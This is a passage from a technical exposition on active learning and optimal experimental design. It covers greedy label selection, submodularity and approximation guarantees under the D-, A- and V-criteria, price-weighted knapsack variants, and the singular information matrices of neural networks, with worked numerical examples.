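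Even so, correcting for overlap helped a good deal in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments. They made three slightly noisy copies of every image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and chose images to label ten at a time. BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD performed well despite the copies. On ordinary MNIST, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95 per cent accuracy and BALD needed 250. Kirsch and colleagues warn that neither method works well when some classes are much more common than others in the test set, because both are designed to learn about every class regardless of how often it occurs.

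### Tighter bounds for a particular pool

The 63 per cent guarantee holds even for the worst possible pool, and after making a list the buyer can often prove a better one for the pool at hand. By the argument used in the proof, the best value F is at most f(S) plus the k largest marginal gains still available. In the example with the diagonal input, greedy selection ended at 8.59, and the only remaining input had a gain of 1.34. The best possible value was therefore at most 9.94, so the greedy list was guaranteed to reach at least 86 per cent of it (it actually reached 93 per cent). This check also bounds the difference between the best and greedy log determinants, which gives a guarantee for the determinant itself. Here the best determinant could be at most 3.8 times as large as the greedy one.

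Another refinement uses curvature, a measure of how much the gains diminish. The curvature c is one minus the smallest ratio, across the pool, of an example's marginal gain when added last to its gain when added first. Conforti and Cornuéjols showed in 1984 that greedy selection reaches at least (1 − e^(−c))/c of the best value. This is the usual 63 per cent at c = 1 and 79 per cent at c = 0.5. It approaches 100 per cent as c approaches zero, because the examples no longer overlap and ranking them once is enough. Dutta and colleagues report that the best factor any efficient method can guarantee is 1 − c/e, which is 82 per cent at c = 0.5.

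The log determinant has low curvature when the examples' gradients are nearly perpendicular. *SPICE* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much an example's gain falls by the squared inner products of its gradient with those already chosen.

I would not expect much from this refinement when the pool is large.

A pool of 100,000 messages probably contains many similar ones, and curvature depends on how much an example gains when it is added after all the others. If the pool includes 1,000 copies of the input (3, 0), with r = 1, the gain of the last copy is about 0.001, compared with 2.30 for the first. The curvature is then above 0.999, and the guarantee is 63 per cent again.

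### Making the search fast

A naive greedy search computes a new determinant for every candidate at every step. According to *Optimal Sensor Placement in Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection* (2026), this takes on the order of nk⁴ operations for n candidates and k purchases, which is 10^17 for the company's messages. The paper's benchmark is an incremental version that avoids most of this work.

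The formula used to prove diminishing returns also shows how to reduce the computation. After choosing z, we subtract (x′A⁻¹z)²/(1 + z′A⁻¹z) from each candidate's variance, which takes about d multiplications per candidate. With 100 parameters, the whole search then takes roughly 10^10 operations. If there are more parameters than labels, working with inner products between examples takes less computation. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the chosen inputs, so M = XX′. Then det(I + XX′/r) = det(I + X′X/r), and X′X has only k rows and columns, however many parameters the model has.

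Lazy evaluation, which Minoux introduced in 1978, saves more. Gains never rise, so a gain computed at an earlier step is an upper bound on the current gain. The method sorts the candidates by their most recently computed gains and updates only the top one. If its new gain is still at least as large as the next candidate's old one, no other candidate can have a larger gain. In the pool with the copy, the copy's gain falls from 2.30 to 0.64 when it is recomputed after the first selection, so the search moves on to (0, 2). Lazy evaluation returns the same list as ordinary greedy selection if ties are broken consistently. It can take just as long in the worst case, but Dutta and colleagues say it is often orders of magnitude faster.

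For very large pools, stochastic greedy selection evaluates only a fresh random sample of candidates at each step. Sampling (n/k)log(1/ε) candidates guarantees at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the best value on average. With ε = 0.01, the company would examine about 460 messages per step instead of nearly 100,000.

### Labels with different prices

So far every label has cost the same, but in practice a long contract costs more to label than a short message, and a specialist charges more than a crowd worker. Greedy selection has no guarantee if it ignores these prices, because an expensive early choice can use up most of the budget. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) makes this point in a study of which benchmarks to run on language models.

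Ranking examples by marginal gain divided by price, the obvious remedy, can fail just as badly. Suppose the budget is 100, and the pool contains one item with a price of 1 and a gain of 2 and another with a price of 100 and a gain of 100. The cheap item has the better ratio, 2 against 1, so the buyer takes it first. The remaining 99 is too little for the expensive item, so the total gain is 2 instead of 100. Raising the budget and the expensive item's price and gain together can make the total gain an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible.

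The standard repair is to compare the greedy list with the best single item that fits the budget and keep whichever has the larger gain. In this example, it recovers the full 100. Its exact guarantee took decades to establish. Researchers often quoted 0.393 of the optimal gain, but the original proof had a gap. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) closed the gap and raised the figure to 0.405. *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) showed that the true constant could not exceed 0.42945, and *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) proved that it is 0.42944.

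The worst case they describe has two large items, each costing about 46 per cent of the budget, and one small item that costs exactly the rest. The pool also has many cheap items that overlap slightly with these three and always have a marginally better ratio of value to cost. The buyer buys cheap items and then the small one until neither large item fits. Switching to a single large item doesn't help, because each is worth only 43 per cent of the best total.

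Details of the procedure change the guarantee:

| Procedure, ranking by gain per price | Guaranteed share of the best gain |
|---|---|
| Greedy list alone | none |
| Stop at the first item that does not fit, then compare with the best single item | 0.358 |
| Skip items that do not fit, then compare with the best single item | 0.429 |
| Try adding the best single extra item at every stage of the greedy list | 0.5 |
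| Run the greedy search from every possible starting pair | 0.632 |

The last procedure restores the full 63 per cent, but a pool of 100,000 messages has about five billion pairs to consider. Most label buyers don't need it. Baliga and colleagues show that if no item costs more than a fraction δ of the budget, the greedy list alone reaches at least 1 − e^(−(1 − δ)) of the best gain. When each label costs at most 1 per cent of the budget, the guarantee is 62.8 per cent, almost the same as with equal prices. The worst case requires an item that costs about 44 per cent of the budget or more, which is unlikely for single messages but quite possible when the budget is $100 and an hour with an expert costs $45.

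## What is proved about greedy selection under the A-criterion

Under the A-criterion, an example's marginal gain is how much it reduces the trace of the inverse information matrix. In linear regression, that trace is the total variance of the parameters. The gain is never negative, but it can rise as more examples are selected, so the A-criterion is not submodular and the 63 per cent guarantee does not apply. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) credits Krause and colleagues with showing this in 2008. A pool of three examples is enough to show how the gain can rise.

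### A counterexample

Suppose a linear regression has two parameters, a noise variance of 1 and an initial information matrix of diag(1, 0.1), so the two variances start at 1 and 10. The budget covers two labels, and the pool is

b = (√999, 0), x = (√1000, √10), c = (0, √0.025)

| Labels bought | Trace of the inverse | Reduction from 11 |
|---|---|---|
| b | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| x | 9.18 | 1.82 |
| c | 9.00 | 2.00 |
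| b and c | 8.00 | 3.00 |
| c and x | 7.48 | 3.52 |
| b and x | 0.20 | 10.80 |

A label on x cuts the trace by 1.82 on its own and by 9.80 after a label on b. Dividing the label on x by √10 gives 10θ₁ + θ₂ plus a little noise. Before we collect any labels, 10θ₁ has a variance of 100 and θ₂ has a variance of 10, so the label on x mostly reflects θ₁ and leaves θ₂ nearly as uncertain as before. Once a label on b has given a precise estimate of θ₁, the label on x gives θ₂ almost directly.

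Greedy selection takes c first because c has the largest single gain, 2.00. It then adds x and stops at 3.52, which is 33 per cent of the 10.80 that b and x would achieve.

The formula for the gain shows where diminishing returns break down. Let A be the information matrix of the list so far, including the initial information. Taking the trace of the inverse formula from the previous section, an example x reduces the total variance by

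x′A⁻²x/(1 + x′A⁻¹x)

Selecting b first lowers the numerator of this fraction from 2,000 to 1,000, but it lowers the denominator proportionally more, from 1,101 to 102, so the fraction rises. The gain under the D-criterion is the logarithm of the denominator alone, which can only fall. Here it falls from log 1,101 = 7.00 to log 102 = 4.62.

Greedy selection under the D-criterion would have chosen x and then b, the best pair for A. Switching to D works for this pool but not in general, since D can also use the budget on a direction that is already well measured, as the earlier example with u and v showed. The problem comes from examples that mix directions. If every two inputs in the pool were either parallel or perpendicular, and the initial information were a multiple of the identity, the A-criterion would be submodular.

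### Approximate submodularity

Chamon and Ribeiro wanted to explain why greedy selection often works well for the A-criterion even though the theorem does not apply. They use a number α to measure how badly a criterion violates diminishing returns. α is the largest number such that the gain from adding an example to a list is always at least α times the gain from adding it to any longer list that contains the first. A submodular criterion has an α of at least 1.

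The proof of the 63 per cent guarantee then needs one change. The separate gains of the examples in the best set used to add up to at least the remaining gap. Now they add up to at least α times the gap, so each greedy step closes at least α/k of it. After k steps, greedy selection has achieved at least

1 − exp(−α)

of the best possible reduction in variance. Buying k/α labels instead of k restores the 63 per cent.

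Computing α exactly means checking every pair of lists, so Chamon and Ribeiro prove a lower bound. Suppose the shorter list has a labels, the initial information matrix has smallest and largest eigenvalues p and q, and no example's information matrix has an eigenvalue above ℓ. Then

α ≥ p/(q + aℓ)

For the three-example pool, p = 0.1, q = 1, ℓ = 1,010, and the shorter list has at most one label. The bound on α is about 0.0001, which guarantees 0.01 per cent of the best reduction. A finer version of the theorem, with a separate α for each step, guarantees about 5 per cent. If no example is chosen twice, the true α is 0.11, because choosing b reduces the trace by 1.00 on its own and by 8.99 after x. This α would still guarantee only 10.5 per cent.

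With a ridge term r as the only initial information, the bound is r/(r + (k − 1)ℓ) for a budget of k labels. As the examples become less informative, the bound approaches 1 and the guarantee approaches 63 per cent. But to get close to 63 per cent, the whole budget of labels must carry little information. For a guarantee of 60 per cent, (k − 1)ℓ can be at most about a tenth of r. The k labels together then cannot reduce the variance in any direction by much more than 9 per cent, which would rarely justify the cost of labelling.

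The limit also depends on the initial information being the same in every direction. If the initial information matrix is diag(1, 0.1), the bound never exceeds 0.1, however weak the examples are. The true α still approaches 1 as the examples get weaker, because very weak examples hardly affect one another's gains.

Chamon and Ribeiro argue that losing the guarantee matters less when labels are very informative, because most sets then perform about equally well. They make an exception for highly correlated examples. The counterexample falls under this exception because b and x point in almost the same direction, as many pairs in a large pool probably do.

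In their simulations, the bound is useful only when the noise is much stronger than the signal. They fit 20 parameters using 40 experiments chosen from a pool of 200, with five measurements per experiment. When the signal had a tenth of the power of the noise, α was effectively about 0.75, so 55 greedy choices were guaranteed to achieve at least 63 per cent of what the best 40 experiments could. When signal and noise had equal power, the guarantee fell to about 10 per cent. In that setting, where an experiment may be repeated, the earlier bound in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization* gives 0.00025 per cent.

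Greedy selection can do much better than these figures. Chamon and Ribeiro also used it to decide which of 1,620 films a new user of a recommendation service should rate. With ten ratings, the mean absolute error in predicting the user's other ratings was 2.3, and it fell below 1.8 with 35 or more. Choosing films at random gave errors between 2.8 and 3.3. The theorem does not explain this success, because with their assumed prior variance of 100, the bound on α for ten films is only about 0.001, even if each rating carries just one unit of information.

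### The variance that remains

Even with a guarantee on how much it reduces the variance, greedy selection can leave much more variance than the best set. If the best set reduces the variance from 1 to 0.001 and greedy selection reduces it to 0.5, greedy selection has achieved about half of the possible reduction but leaves 500 times as much variance. In the counterexample, greedy selection leaves 7.48, about 38 times the 0.197 left by the best pair.

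Mussmann (2026), in *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning*, proves the first bound on this ratio for greedy selection. It depends on the maximum initial leverage score, h, which is the largest value of x′P⁻¹x in the pool, where P is the initial information matrix. This is the variance of the model's first prediction at x, divided by the noise variance. The total variance left by greedy selection is at most

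h + 1.582

times the variance left by the best set.

The proof bounds the increase in 1/t, where t = tr A⁻¹. Adding one example x raises 1/t by at least x′A⁻²x/(t²(1 + x′A⁻¹x)). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that adding several examples together raises it by at most the sum of their values of x′A⁻²x/t². Each example's term in this sum is 1 + x′A⁻¹x times its lower bound, and this factor is at most 1 + h. The separate gains therefore add up to at least 1/(1 + h) of the joint gain, so the argument about closing the gap applies with 1/(1 + h) in place of α. Taking reciprocals then gives the bound.

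For the three-example pool, h is 1,100, so the bound is about 1,102, far above the actual value of 38. But no analysis could remove the bound's dependence on h, because Mussmann also constructs pools where greedy selection leaves (1 + h)/5 times the lowest achievable variance. The smallest such pool has four parameters, eight examples and a budget of four. Four of the examples are short, and each lies along one axis and cuts one parameter's variance by 80 per cent. The other four are long and mix all the parameters with different signs. The long examples together would determine all four parameters almost exactly, but any one alone leaves most combinations of the parameters unknown, so greedy selection picks the short ones. With h = 1,000, it leaves about 200 times as much variance as the long ones would.

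Mussmann's bound does not weaken as the budget grows, unlike the bound on α. In a simulation with 20 parameters, 1,000 random inputs of length one and a ridge term of 1, h is 1 and the factor is 2.58 for any number of labels. The bound from Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem stops guaranteeing anything useful at around ten labels. A small ridge term weakens Mussmann's bound too. With the same inputs and a ridge term of 0.01, the factor is about 102. A buyer can lower h by first labelling a broad sample, because P then includes the information from those labels. The guarantee then compares greedy selection with the best use of the remaining budget.

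In linear regression with known noise, the result also applies when each label is seen before the next is chosen. The variance does not depend on the labels' values, so choosing the best next label each time produces the same greedy list with or without waiting. A buyer who needs a stronger guarantee can use the rounding methods described earlier, which do not rely on diminishing returns.

### Criteria aimed at predictions

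The V-criterion equals tr(A⁻¹L), where L is the average of xx′ over the inputs of interest. If half of those inputs are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), V is half the A-value, so the same counterexample applies.

Greedy selection does even worse when the target is narrower. Suppose only predictions at (0, 1) matter, so the criterion is the variance of θ₂ alone. Then b has zero gain by itself, although it belongs to the best pair. Greedy selection again selects c and x, and achieves 26 per cent of the possible reduction. Making θ₁ more uncertain at the start and c weaker can push that share arbitrarily close to zero. The previous section's control question, for a judge who may have reversed every answer, has the same effect as b.

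Both repairs extend to V if L is invertible. Mussmann's bound keeps the same h regardless of the inputs of interest. Chamon and Ribeiro's bound on α must be divided by the ratio of L's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, so it is 100 times weaker if the inputs of interest vary 100 times as much in one direction as in another.

For classifiers, the usual counterpart of V is the Fisher information ratio, tr(I_q⁻¹I_p), where I_p is the average information matrix over the inputs of interest and I_q is the average over the selected examples. According to Sourati and colleagues, Zhang and Oles introduced this ratio to active learning in 2000 and made a claim about its meaning without including the proof. Sourati and colleagues prove a related result that, in large samples, the Fisher ratio is an upper bound on the expected variance of the log-likelihood ratio. The log-likelihood ratio compares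 the log probability of a test label under the estimated parameters with that under the true ones. Minimising the Fisher ratio therefore lowers an upper bound on this variance, but may not lower the variance itself.

Hoi, Jin and colleagues (2006), in *Batch Mode Active Learning and Its Application to Medical Image Classification*, obtained a 63 per cent guarantee for logistic regression by simplifying the ratio until it was submodular. They added a small ridge δ to both matrices, then made two approximations.

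The first approximation drops a term of about δ tr I_q⁻¹ because δ is small. But each direction the batch gives no information about contributes 1/δ to that trace, and so adds about 1 to the ratio however small δ is. Dropping the term probably does less harm than this suggests, because batches of the same size usually leave the same number of such directions.

The second approximation matters more. For inputs of length one, it replaces the variance x′I_q⁻¹x with 1/(x′I_qx), which would be the variance if every perpendicular direction were already known. In the counterexample, after a label on x alone, the true variance of θ₂ is 9.09, but this approximation gives 0.10. The approximation makes the objective submodular by removing the confounding that makes one example more valuable after another has been chosen. The 63 per cent guarantee applies to the simplified objective and gives no definite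 bound on the ratio.

Hoi and colleagues tested the method on 2,785 medical images in 15 categories, starting with 40 labeled images and adding 20 at a time. They measured F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. After the first batch, F1 averaged 59.8 across the categories. With the same type of classifier, choosing the 20 images with the most uncertain predictions gave 58.5, and choosing at random gave 53.5. Most of the improvement over random selection therefore came from choosing uncertain images, and the rest came from allowing for overlap. Sourati and colleagues later extended the submodularity proof from logistic regression to any classifier that models the label given the input, but their proof is also for an approximation to the ratio.

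### Information about a target

Measuring information instead of variance does not restore diminishing returns if the information is about only some of the unknown parameters. Seeger (2009), in *On the Submodularity of Linear Experimental Design*, notes that information about all the parameters of a linear model with normal noise is submodular, but that mutual information in general is not. In the counterexample, a label on x gives 0.05 nats of information about θ₂ on its own and 1.97 nats after a label on b.

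Expected predictive information gain, a criterion of this kind, measures how much a candidate's label would reveal, on average, about the label of an input of interest. Kirsch and Gal state that it is usually not submodular. They also connect it to the Fisher ratio. For models like logistic regression, half the ratio is approximately an upper bound on the information about the parameters that the labels of interest would still add after the chosen examples are labelled. Minimising the ratio therefore approximately maximises the predictive gain. The bound uses the inequality log(1 + t) ≤ t. The two sides are close when t is 0.1, but when t is 10 the left side is 2.4 and the right side is 10, so the bound is loosest early on, when predictions are still very uncertain. BAIT, a method for neural networks that builds a batch by adding examples and then removing some, uses the same ratio as its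 objective.

In *Active Few-Shot Fine-Tuning*, Hübotter, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) apply a similar criterion to fine-tuning, in which an already trained network learns a specific task from a few more examples. Their rule, ITL, picks the example whose label gives the most information about the network's outputs on a set of target inputs. They treat the network as a linear model on fixed features. Greedy selection of a batch then achieves at least a fraction 1 − exp(−κ) of the maximum possible information, where κ compares the separate gains of a group of examples with their joint gain, as 1/(1 + h) did in Mussmann's proof.

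If every candidate is itself one of the target inputs, κ is at least 1 and the guarantee is 63 per cent. A candidate's label then depends on the target outputs only through the output at that candidate, so the proof for BatchBALD applies. But if the noise is also equal on every label, ITL picks the candidate with the most uncertain prediction, as greedy D-selection does, so the target no longer influences the choice.

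Hübotter and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the variance at each target input falls towards the lowest level that labels from the pool could achieve. The theorem does not compare the greedy list with the best one. After n labels, the variance exceeds that lowest level by at most Cγ/√n, where γ is the most information that any n labels could give. In their derivation, C grows with the square of the pool size. For 100,000 messages, C is at least 20 billion times the largest prior variance, so the bound is too loose to be useful at any realistic budget.

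Their experiments do not meet the condition for the 63 per cent guarantee, because the target images were not in the pool. One task was to recognise the digits 3, 6 and 9 using examples from the full MNIST training set. In another, a network pre-trained on ImageNet had to learn ten of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Selecting examples with ITL gave higher accuracy than random selection and every existing method they tried. On CIFAR-100, choosing batches greedily also beat taking the ten highest-scoring images at once.

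The pool images already had labels, so this was subset selection. But ITL scores candidates without using their labels, so it could equally be used to choose which labels to buy. A good part of its advantage came from finding relevant images. It picked images from the target categories more than twice as often as a search for the images most similar to the target. Only about a tenth of images picked at random from CIFAR-100 would come from those categories. A company whose pool already consists of the messages it wants to classify would gain less from ITL.

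## What is proved when the information matrix is singular

Suppose the company's classifier is a network with a million parameters, and the budget still covers 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Each label adds an outer product gg′ to M, where g is the gradient of the network's output times the square root of p(1 − p). An outer product has rank one, and parallel gradients add nothing to the rank, as *The explicit constraint force method for optimal experimental design* (2026) notes. So M has rank at most 1,000, and the labels give no information about at least 999,000 independent directions in parameter space.

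The determinant of M is then zero, and the trace of its inverse is infinite, for every list of 1,000 messages the company could buy. Without a prior, all the lists therefore score the same on the D- and A-criteria.

### Directions that no label can inform

Labeling more examples raises the rank of the information matrix, but often not to full rank. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) calls a model regular at a parameter value if the matrix is positive definite there, and singular otherwise, and it describes networks of virtually any architecture as singular. In logistic regression, by contrast, the matrix is invertible whenever the input varies, according to *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025).

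For one simple kind of network, the exact conditions are known. Fukumizu, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, studied networks with one layer of hidden units, each of which computes s(u′x + c), where s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Output weights then combine the units and add a constant. If the inputs cover the whole space, the information matrix is singular exactly when at least one of these holds:

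1. Some unit has incoming weights u of zero. Its output is constant, so it duplicates the constant in the output.
2. Some unit has output weights of zero. Changing its incoming weights then has no effect.
3. Two units have the same u and c, or the same with opposite signs. Weight can then move from one unit to the other without changing the output. (With opposite signs, the two units' outputs add up to one, and the constant absorbs the difference.)

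In each case the network has a redundant hidden unit. To remedy this, Fukumizu's procedure removes a unit or merges two during training if doing so changes the network's output by less than A/N in mean square, where N is the number of training examples and A is a small constant.

Fukumizu tested active selection with a version of the Fisher ratio, choosing a distribution to draw new inputs from instead of picking them from a pool. In one experiment the network had three hidden units but the true function needed only one, so the information matrix was singular at the true function. Over 30 training runs, adding 100 examples at a time, active selection gave clearly lower average error than drawing inputs from the natural distribution. It also reduced the error when no network of this kind could match the true function exactly.

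Pruning does not remove the singularity in most modern networks. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) state in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the matrix is singular at every nontrivial setting of the weights if the hidden units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. One reason is the rescaling described earlier, which works on any such unit, no matter how useful it is.

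Attention layers, which language models use to combine information from different words, have many more such directions. The attention scores depend on two d-by-k matrices, A and B, only through the product AB′. For any invertible k-by-k matrix T, replacing A by AT and B by B(T⁻¹)′ leaves that product unchanged. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) shows that this produces k² uninformed directions when A and B have full rank. With d = 4,096 and k = 128, there are 16,384 uninformed directions and about a million parameters in A and B. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a symmetry of the same form in the other two matrices of an attention head.

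Even the last layer of a classifier is singular if it uses the standard softmax, which turns one score per class into probabilities. For a vector of class probabilities p, the information about the scores is

diag(p) − pp′

Multiplying the all-ones vector by diag(p) gives p, and so does multiplying it by pp′, because the probabilities sum to one. Multiplying it by diag(p) − pp′ therefore gives zero, so labels carry no information about a constant added to every score. With 512 features and ten classes, the last layer has 5,120 weights, and there are 512 directions in that weight space about which labels give no information, however many labels the company buys.

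The usual fix is to set one class's weights to zero. Without a ridge, the D-criterion then ranks lists of examples the same way whichever class that is. The A-criterion's ranking may depend on the class, because it sums the variances of the differences between the other classes' weights and that class's weights.

When selecting examples, the company can ignore the directions that these symmetries leave uninformed, because they are the same for every list and moving along them changes no prediction. A small budget leaves other directions without information. These differ from list to list and some of them affect predictions, so they matter for selection.

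### Replacing the inverse with a pseudo-inverse

A pseudo-inverse inverts the non-zero eigenvalues of a matrix and leaves the zeros as they are. For M = diag(1, 0), the trace of the pseudo-inverse is 1. Suppose the company now buys a label that adds 0.01 to the second diagonal entry. The trace rises to 1 + 100 = 101. A lower trace is supposed to be better, so the label makes the score much worse even though it adds information.

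The problem is that the original score of 1 gives the unmeasured parameter a variance of zero. A company that minimised this score would keep buying labels along the first axis, since a second label there lowers the trace from 1 to 0.5. Replacing the determinant with the product of the non-zero eigenvalues has the same fault, because the product falls from 1 to 0.01 when the new label is added.

Chamon and Ribeiro point out that with a pseudo-inverse and no prior, adding experiments no longer always shrinks the error covariance. Their guarantees for greedy selection do not cover this case.

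The pseudo-inverse works when the unmeasured directions are irrelevant. If the company cares only about the first parameter, diag(1, 0) is a sensible plan and 1 is the right variance. Statisticians call design for one chosen combination of parameters c-optimal design, and *Quantum process tomography via optimal design of experiments* (2019) gives it as the typical case in which the best design is singular. The ordinary Cramér–Rao bound fails for a singular matrix, but a generalised inverse can play a comparable role for the measured directions, according to *Ultimate limit on learning non-Markovian behavior* (2023).

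*Quantum process tomography* also describes a repair that mixes the information matrix with a small share of the matrix from a regular design. A million-parameter network has no such design here, because labelling all 100,000 messages in the pool would still leave at least 900,000 directions with no information.

### Adding a ridge term

With a ridge term r, the D-criterion becomes log det(I + M/r), which is monotone and submodular whatever the rank of the information matrix M, so the 63 per cent greedy guarantee applies again. But the value of r can affect which messages the search selects.

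When r is much larger than the eigenvalues of M, log det(I + M/r) is approximately tr M/r. This is the T-criterion, which ignores redundancy. Consider again choosing two points to label from the earlier pool of (3, 0), its exact copy and (0, 2). With r = 1, greedy selection chose one of the copies and then (0, 2). With any r above 7.2, it chooses both copies. They are also the best pair by the criterion, so the guarantee does not prevent this choice. *Properties of using Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments* (2020) describes a similar failure for a criterion based on the average trace, where the best designs can have fewer distinct points than the model has parameters.

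When r is tiny, the score depends mainly on the rank of M. With r = 10⁻⁶, ten perpendicular gradients of length one score 10 log(1 + 10⁶) = 138.2 nats, and the guarantee is 63 per cent of that, or 87.3. Ten gradients of length one that are nearly copies of each other, with an inner product of 0.997 between every pair (an angle of about 4 degrees), score 88.2, which meets the guarantee. Yet in nine of the ten directions they span, they provide 0.003 units of information instead of 1, so the standard errors there are about 18 times as large.

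Greedy selection would not choose these near-copies if the perpendicular gradients were in the pool, because a perpendicular gradient has the larger gain at every step after the first. The pool-specific check described earlier also helps little. If the pool held ten more perpendicular gradients, each would still have a gain of 13.8 after the first ten, and the check would certify only 50 per cent.

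A tiny ridge can also change which examples greedy selection chooses. Suppose the labels so far give one unit of information along some direction. With a ridge of r = 10⁻⁶, a gradient of length 0.01 in a new direction has a gain of log 101 = 4.6. A gradient of length 10 along the measured direction has almost the same gain, though it carries a million times as much information.

This follows from what r means as a prior. Setting r to 10⁻⁶ amounts to assuming that each parameter could easily be 1,000 away from its starting value, so even a very weak label gives a great deal of information about a new direction. That assumption is absurd for a trained network whose weights will barely change during fine-tuning. If the company expects weights to change by about 0.1, the matching ridge is 100. In practice, people often choose r to keep the computation stable and may not realise that they have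 also chosen a prior.

The ridge does not supply information about the data either. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about training penalties, which can add curvature in a direction without making it any easier to use data to distinguish parameter values along that direction.

### Comparing gradients with each other

An earlier section rewrote the determinant in terms of inner products to save computation. If G is the k-by-k matrix of inner products between the chosen gradients, then

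det(I + M/r) = det(I + G/r)

The symmetries described above need no special treatment, because every gradient is perpendicular to the directions they leave uninformed.

This form also shows what a tiny ridge does. If the chosen gradients are linearly independent, then as r shrinks

log det(I + M/r) ≈ k log(1/r) + log det G

The first term is the same for every independent list of k examples, so these lists differ only in the second term, log det G. The determinant of G is the square of the volume of the box whose edges are the gradients. For the ten perpendicular gradients, log det G is 0 and all 138.2 nats come from the first term. For the near-copies, log det G is −50.0. A list can therefore meet a percentage guarantee on the total even if its log det G is far below that of the best list.

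If we drop the first term and maximise log det G directly, the gain from a new example is the logarithm of the squared distance from its gradient to the space that the earlier gradients span. That distance never grows as the list gets longer, so the function is still submodular. But the gain is negative when the distance is below one, so Singh and Xie's objection to the D-criterion without a ridge applies here too.

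### Bias

The criteria so far measure only variance, or variance under a prior. When a model has more parameters than labels, its fit can also be wrong because the labels give no information about some directions in parameter space. Shoham and Avron (2021), in *Experimental Design for Overparameterized Learning*, analyze both sources of error for linear regression.

Many parameter vectors then fit the labels perfectly, and they study the shortest one, called the minimum-norm solution. Let M now be the plain sum of xx′ over the chosen inputs, with the noise variance s² kept separate. Let P be the projection onto the space those inputs span, θ₀ the true parameters, M⁺ the pseudo-inverse, and L the average of xx′ over the inputs of interest. The expected squared error of the predictions is

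θ₀′(I − P)L(I − P)θ₀ + s² tr(LM⁺)

The first term is the squared bias. The minimum-norm solution sets the parameters to zero in every direction the labeled examples don't cover, so the bias depends on how large the true parameters are in those directions. The second term is the variance, which is the V-criterion with a pseudo-inverse in place of the inverse.

In the earlier example of diag(1, 0) and the label that adds 0.01, let both true parameters be 1 and, for simplicity, let L be the identity.

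| Noise variance | Error before the extra label | Error after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 + 0.04 = 1.04 | 0 + 4.04 = 4.04 |
| 0.0004 | 1 + 0.0004 = 1.0004 | 0 + 0.0404 = 0.0404 |

The extra label harms the minimum-norm solution when the noise variance is larger, but removes 96 per cent of the error when it is smaller. The solution's variance rises by a factor of 101 in both rows, so anyone choosing labels by variance alone would reject the label in the second case, where it is most useful. A ridge in the fit itself can prevent the harm in the first row. With a ridge of 0.04, the error falls from 1.04 to 0.84.

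The harm in the first row is a small instance of double descent. As labels are added, the error of a minimum-norm fit falls, rises sharply as the number of labels approaches the number of parameters, and then falls again. Shoham and Avron simulated this with 100 parameters, a pool of 500 inputs and a noise standard deviation of 0.2. They collected up to 120 labels, choosing the inputs in three ways: at random, by greedily minimising the variance term, and by greedily minimising a combination of bias and variance.

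Random selection showed the usual peak. Variance-only selection did poorly where bias made up much of the error, and the combined criterion did better and reduced the peak. The paper does not prove that it always will, and gives no approximation guarantee for the greedy search.

The bias depends on θ₀, which nobody knows before collecting labels. Shoham and Avron replace the bias with an upper bound and introduce a number t that sets the weight on the variance. If t is zero, only bias counts, and as t grows, variance dominates. They prove that using the usual V-criterion with a ridge r is the same as setting t equal to r, so the ridge also fixes the balance between bias and variance.

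Two ways of removing the ridge from the V-criterion give opposite answers. Using a pseudo-inverse leaves only the variance. Keeping the inverse of M + rI and letting r shrink towards zero leaves almost exactly the bias alone. For diag(1, 0), adding the extra label makes the pseudo-inverse score much worse but the ridge score much better, however small r is.

Shoham and Avron conjecture that counting bias alone works better when parameters far outnumber labels. They compared it with the usual ridge criterion on 112 classification datasets, selecting 50 examples from each. With a ridge of 10, counting bias alone was clearly better on 68 datasets and worse on 19. With a ridge of 0.001, the two were about equal on 99. This fits the theory, since t = r is already close to zero when the ridge is small.

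They also chose images of handwritten digits to train a neural network, without using any labels to choose them. They treated the network as a linear model whose features are its gradients at the start of training, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks under suitable conditions. Labeling about 400 chosen images gave the same accuracy as labeling 600 random ones. A method that retrained after every 100 labels and picked the most uncertain images did worse at first but overtook their method as the training set grew.

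Another way to handle perfect fits is to do without the information matrix. For each unlabelled example, Karzand and Nowak (2020), in *MaxiMin Active Learning in Overparameterized Model Classes*, guess a label and find the smallest-norm function that fits it together with the existing labels. They then request the label of the example with the largest such norm, which is the hardest to fit. With one input and a simple network, this rule reduces to binary search between neighbouring labelled points with opposite labels, so it finds a single boundary among 100,000 evenly spaced points in about 17 steps. Each choice depends on the labels received so far, so the rule can't select all the examples in advance.

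### When the inverse no longer describes the error

A prior or a symmetry argument can make the information matrix invertible, but the matrix can still fail to distinguish more informative inputs from less informative ones. Suppose the model is y = abx + e, with parameters a and b and a noise variance of 1. The gradient's entries are bx and ax, so if the true values of a and b are both zero, the gradient and the information matrix are zero for every x. Any criterion based on the matrix therefore rates an input of 10 no higher than an input of 1, even though labels at 10 determine the product ab ten times as precisely.

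After 100 labels at x = 1, the values that remain plausible are roughly the pairs with ab between −0.2 and 0.2. They form a cross with long arms along both axes. More labels make the arms thinner but never turn the cross into an ellipse.

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models whose information matrix is singular. He explains in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* that layered networks are such models, so the distribution of the estimate does not become normal in large samples. Watanabe and Amari add in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine* that the Bayesian posterior generally does not become normal either. The covariance formula M⁻¹ therefore fails even with unlimited labels.

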